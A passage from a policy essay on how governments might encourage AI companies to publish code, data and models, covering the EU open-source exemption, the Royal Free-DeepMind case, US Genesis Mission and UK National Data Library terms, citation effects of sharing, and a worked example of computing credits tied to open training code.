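The relief is also worth little, because the company's engineers need most of the documentation anyway and the public never sees it. The exemption does not cover models that the law treats as posing a systemic risk, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and these are the models that companies are most secretive about.

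Any legal benefit for "open source" models also gives companies a reason to claim the label. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission excluded models whose licences forbid commercial use or restrict companies above a certain size. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama shouldn't qualify, although Meta calls it open source. The guidelines address restrictive licences but not missing training code and data, which the law never required companies to release.

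Relief from copyright claims would matter more to companies, because fear of lawsuits is a main reason they hide their data sources. A legislature could, for example, cap the damages for companies that publish a full list of the works they copied. Compared with the $3,000 per book in the Anthropic settlement, a cap of $300 per book would save a company that had copied 100,000 books $270 million. But authors would bear that cost, and they would reasonably object to paying for a company's honesty. No legislature seems to have offered this.

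### What the public gets for its data

Governments hold health records, maps, weather observations and court decisions that companies would like to train AI models on. They could ask companies to share more in return for access, but such deals can go badly, as a well-known British case shows.

In September 2015, the Royal Free, a public hospital trust in London, agreed to give Google DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient might have a serious kidney injury. The records covered five years and included information on HIV, drug overdoses and abortions. The public learned how much data was involved only when *New Scientist* obtained the agreement in April 2016.

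In July 2017, Britain's data-protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law. The trust had not told patients enough about how it would use their records, and the regulator doubted that DeepMind needed 1.6 million of them to test the app. The regulator didn't fine the trust but required it to change its practices.

The trust got to use an app, which Google announced in 2021 it would shut down. The original agreement didn't require DeepMind to share its code or publish any research. Requiring this would not have made the transfer lawful, because patients' privacy matters just as much when a company gives something back. But if the trust had published the terms in advance, patients could have objected and other experts could have asked what the public would receive.

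Charging companies is the most obvious way to get something in return for public support. Jeni Tennison, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge, points out that the right price is hard to set and that fees shut out start-ups with little cash. Requiring companies to share their code instead would let those start-ups take part, but their code may be the only thing they have to protect.

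### The Genesis Mission and the National Data Library

The United States and Britain are building large programmes that give companies access to public data. The Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy leads, combines the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories into a shared AI platform. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* describes the mission's first partnerships, including some with leading AI companies. A first funding round gave 342 organisations, some of them companies, access to the platform, according to GovCIO Media & Research.

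The most detailed public terms are in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). They apply to one funding call, so the agreements with the 24 organisations may differ. Each project has either "open" or "proprietary" data rights:

- **Open.** The government gets unlimited rights in all the data that the company delivers, and encourages the company to publish its results.
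- **Proprietary.** The company can have the datasets and models it develops in the project protected for a number of years that the department sets. After that, the government has unlimited rights in them. Trade secrets that the company developed with its own money stay confidential.

A company that works with a national laboratory also signs an agreement with it. One version requires both sides to release the data and any AI model they produce, including its source code, weights and design, under an open-source licence, which is a much stronger condition than NAIRR's. But that version also bars them from exchanging proprietary information, so a company that wants to use its own proprietary data in the project needs a different version, which makes open release optional.

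Another rule rewards openness, perhaps by accident. For two years after a project ends, a company needs the department's approval to give foreign-controlled organisations unpublished data or intellectual property from the project. The rule doesn't apply to an open-source licence for the general public. A company with customers or partners abroad could therefore avoid the restriction by publishing.

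Britain's National Data Library is less developed. In early 2026, the government began to turn data.gov.uk, its website for open data, into the library, according to the Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library*. The library so far consists of some new pages and the old directory of datasets. *National Data Library* (2026), a government progress report from January, describes five trial projects, including one to find households that need help with energy bills. Most open government data in Britain comes with a licence that lets a company train a model on it and sell the result, as long as the company acknowledges the source.

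| | Genesis Mission funding call | National Data Library |
|---|---|---|
| What companies can get | Funding and work with national laboratories | Open government data |
| What they must give back | Rights for the government, at once or after some years | Usually an acknowledgement |
| Whether they must publish code or weights | Only under one version of the laboratory agreement | No |
| Who can take part | American organisations, unless the department makes an exception | Anyone |
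| Position in late 2026 | Sample terms published, final terms negotiated project by project | Under construction, with charges under discussion |

Britain may let public bodies charge more for their data. They can now generally charge only what it costs to supply a copy, but the government asked for views on relaxing this rule in a consultation that closed on 8 September 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT consults on data transfers, AI and re-use of public sector data*. The open-data blogger Owen Boswarva sees this as part of a Treasury campaign to roll back free re-use.

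If the government does charge for the data, it could waive the fee for companies that publish the models and code they build with it. Without a charge to waive, it has little to bargain with. Attaching conditions to data that is now free would also burden many small users in order to influence a few large ones.

Conditions on access make more sense for sensitive data, because someone already has to approve each user. A planned British service will give researchers a single secure access point to health data. Computer Weekly reports that it should start by the end of 2026 and be fully running by December 2030. Its operators could require companies to publish their code, as OpenSAFELY requires of researchers, while the records stay where they are.

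Britain's plan to sell access to cultural collections could lead AI companies to share less. techUK, a trade association, describes a pilot marketplace in which museums and libraries will license digitised material to AI developers. Because licences often forbid redistribution, a company that pays the owners fairly could still be unable to release a fully open model trained on this material.

### Are citations a reward?

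Supporters of sharing often tell researchers that it brings them more citations. As mentioned earlier, Hicsonmez and colleagues found that conference papers with code had twice as many citations as those without. In healthcare AI, Wu and colleagues found that papers with both public data and code had 110% more citations on average than papers with neither. Papers that shared code also tended to have more citations than papers that didn't, but the two groups' citation counts overlapped so much that a single researcher might not notice a difference.

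A gap this large can arise even if sharing code has no effect on citations. Suppose well-known laboratories publish 100 papers and share code for 80, and their papers average 40 citations with or without code. Lesser-known laboratories publish 100 papers and share code for 30, and theirs average 10 citations with or without code. The 110 papers with code then average about 32 citations, nearly twice the average of about 17 for the 90 without it.

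Studies that account for such differences find much smaller effects. *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints on citations* (Colavizza et al., 2024) covered more than 100,000 articles, mostly in the life sciences. Sharing data in a repository was associated with about 4% more citations, but sharing code was not associated with a significant increase. AI researchers reuse each other's code more than biologists do, so the effect may be larger in AI, but it is probably well below a doubling.

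Even a real citation advantage would matter less to a company than to a university. Academics need citations to get jobs, promotions and grants. Citations help a company only indirectly, through its reputation with customers and possible recruits, and its papers can be widely cited even if it shares no code or data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which omits the training method, has thousands of citations. The prospect of more citations may still persuade individual company researchers, who will want a good publication record if they change jobs, but they usually need their employer's permission to release code.

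### Computing credits for training code

A government could combine NAIRR's openness rule with the EU's company-friendly access. For example, it could give a company $2 million of free computing to train a model, on the condition that the company publishes the complete training code under an open-source licence as soon as the model is finished. The company could keep the data and weights private.

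The table shows how four invented companies might weigh the offer, in millions of dollars. The first start-up's advantage is a private collection of photographs, and the second's is an unusual training method.

| | Start-up with private data | Start-up with a secret method | Chip maker | Leading model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from others using the code | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
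| Cost of preparing the code | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Profit lost to rivals | −0.3 | −6.0 | −0.5 | −500.0 |
| Total without the credits | −0.4 | −6.1 | +2.0 | −504.0 |
| Total with the credits | +1.6 | −4.1 | +4.0 | −502.0 |

The offer changes only the decision of the start-up with private data, which would accept and publish code it would otherwise have withheld. The chip maker would also accept, but it would have published anyway because open code helps it sell chips. The other two would refuse. For the leading developer, the credits are worth less than the cost of tidying the code, and it probably has its own data centres.

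If the start-up with the secret method could wait a year before publishing, its loss to rivals might fall from $6 million to $1.5 million, and the offer would leave it $0.4 million better off. Scientists would get the code a year late instead of not at all. The leading developer would still refuse unless the delay were long enough to make the code nearly worthless to rivals.

The government would also pay for some releases that companies would have made anyway. If 100 companies took the credits and 40 of them would have published without them, $200 million would buy 60 extra releases at about $3.3 million each. Excluding companies that already share would save money, but it would punish them for being open, and others might hold back code to qualify.

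If a company released its training code without the data, outsiders couldn't recompute its published score, but they could test the method on their own data and check the code for mistakes, such as training on test questions. If the government wanted the experiments as well as the final run, it could also ask for the training logs. The Genesis terms already require partners to keep logs good enough to reproduce their results, but not to publish them.

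Companies might also take the credits and release something incomplete, as many conference authors have done with nearly empty repositories. The Genesis funding call deals with a similar risk by paying only after officials accept each stage of the work. A computing programme could hold back the last quarter of the credits ($500,000) until an outside team had run the published code on a small public dataset and obtained a working model.
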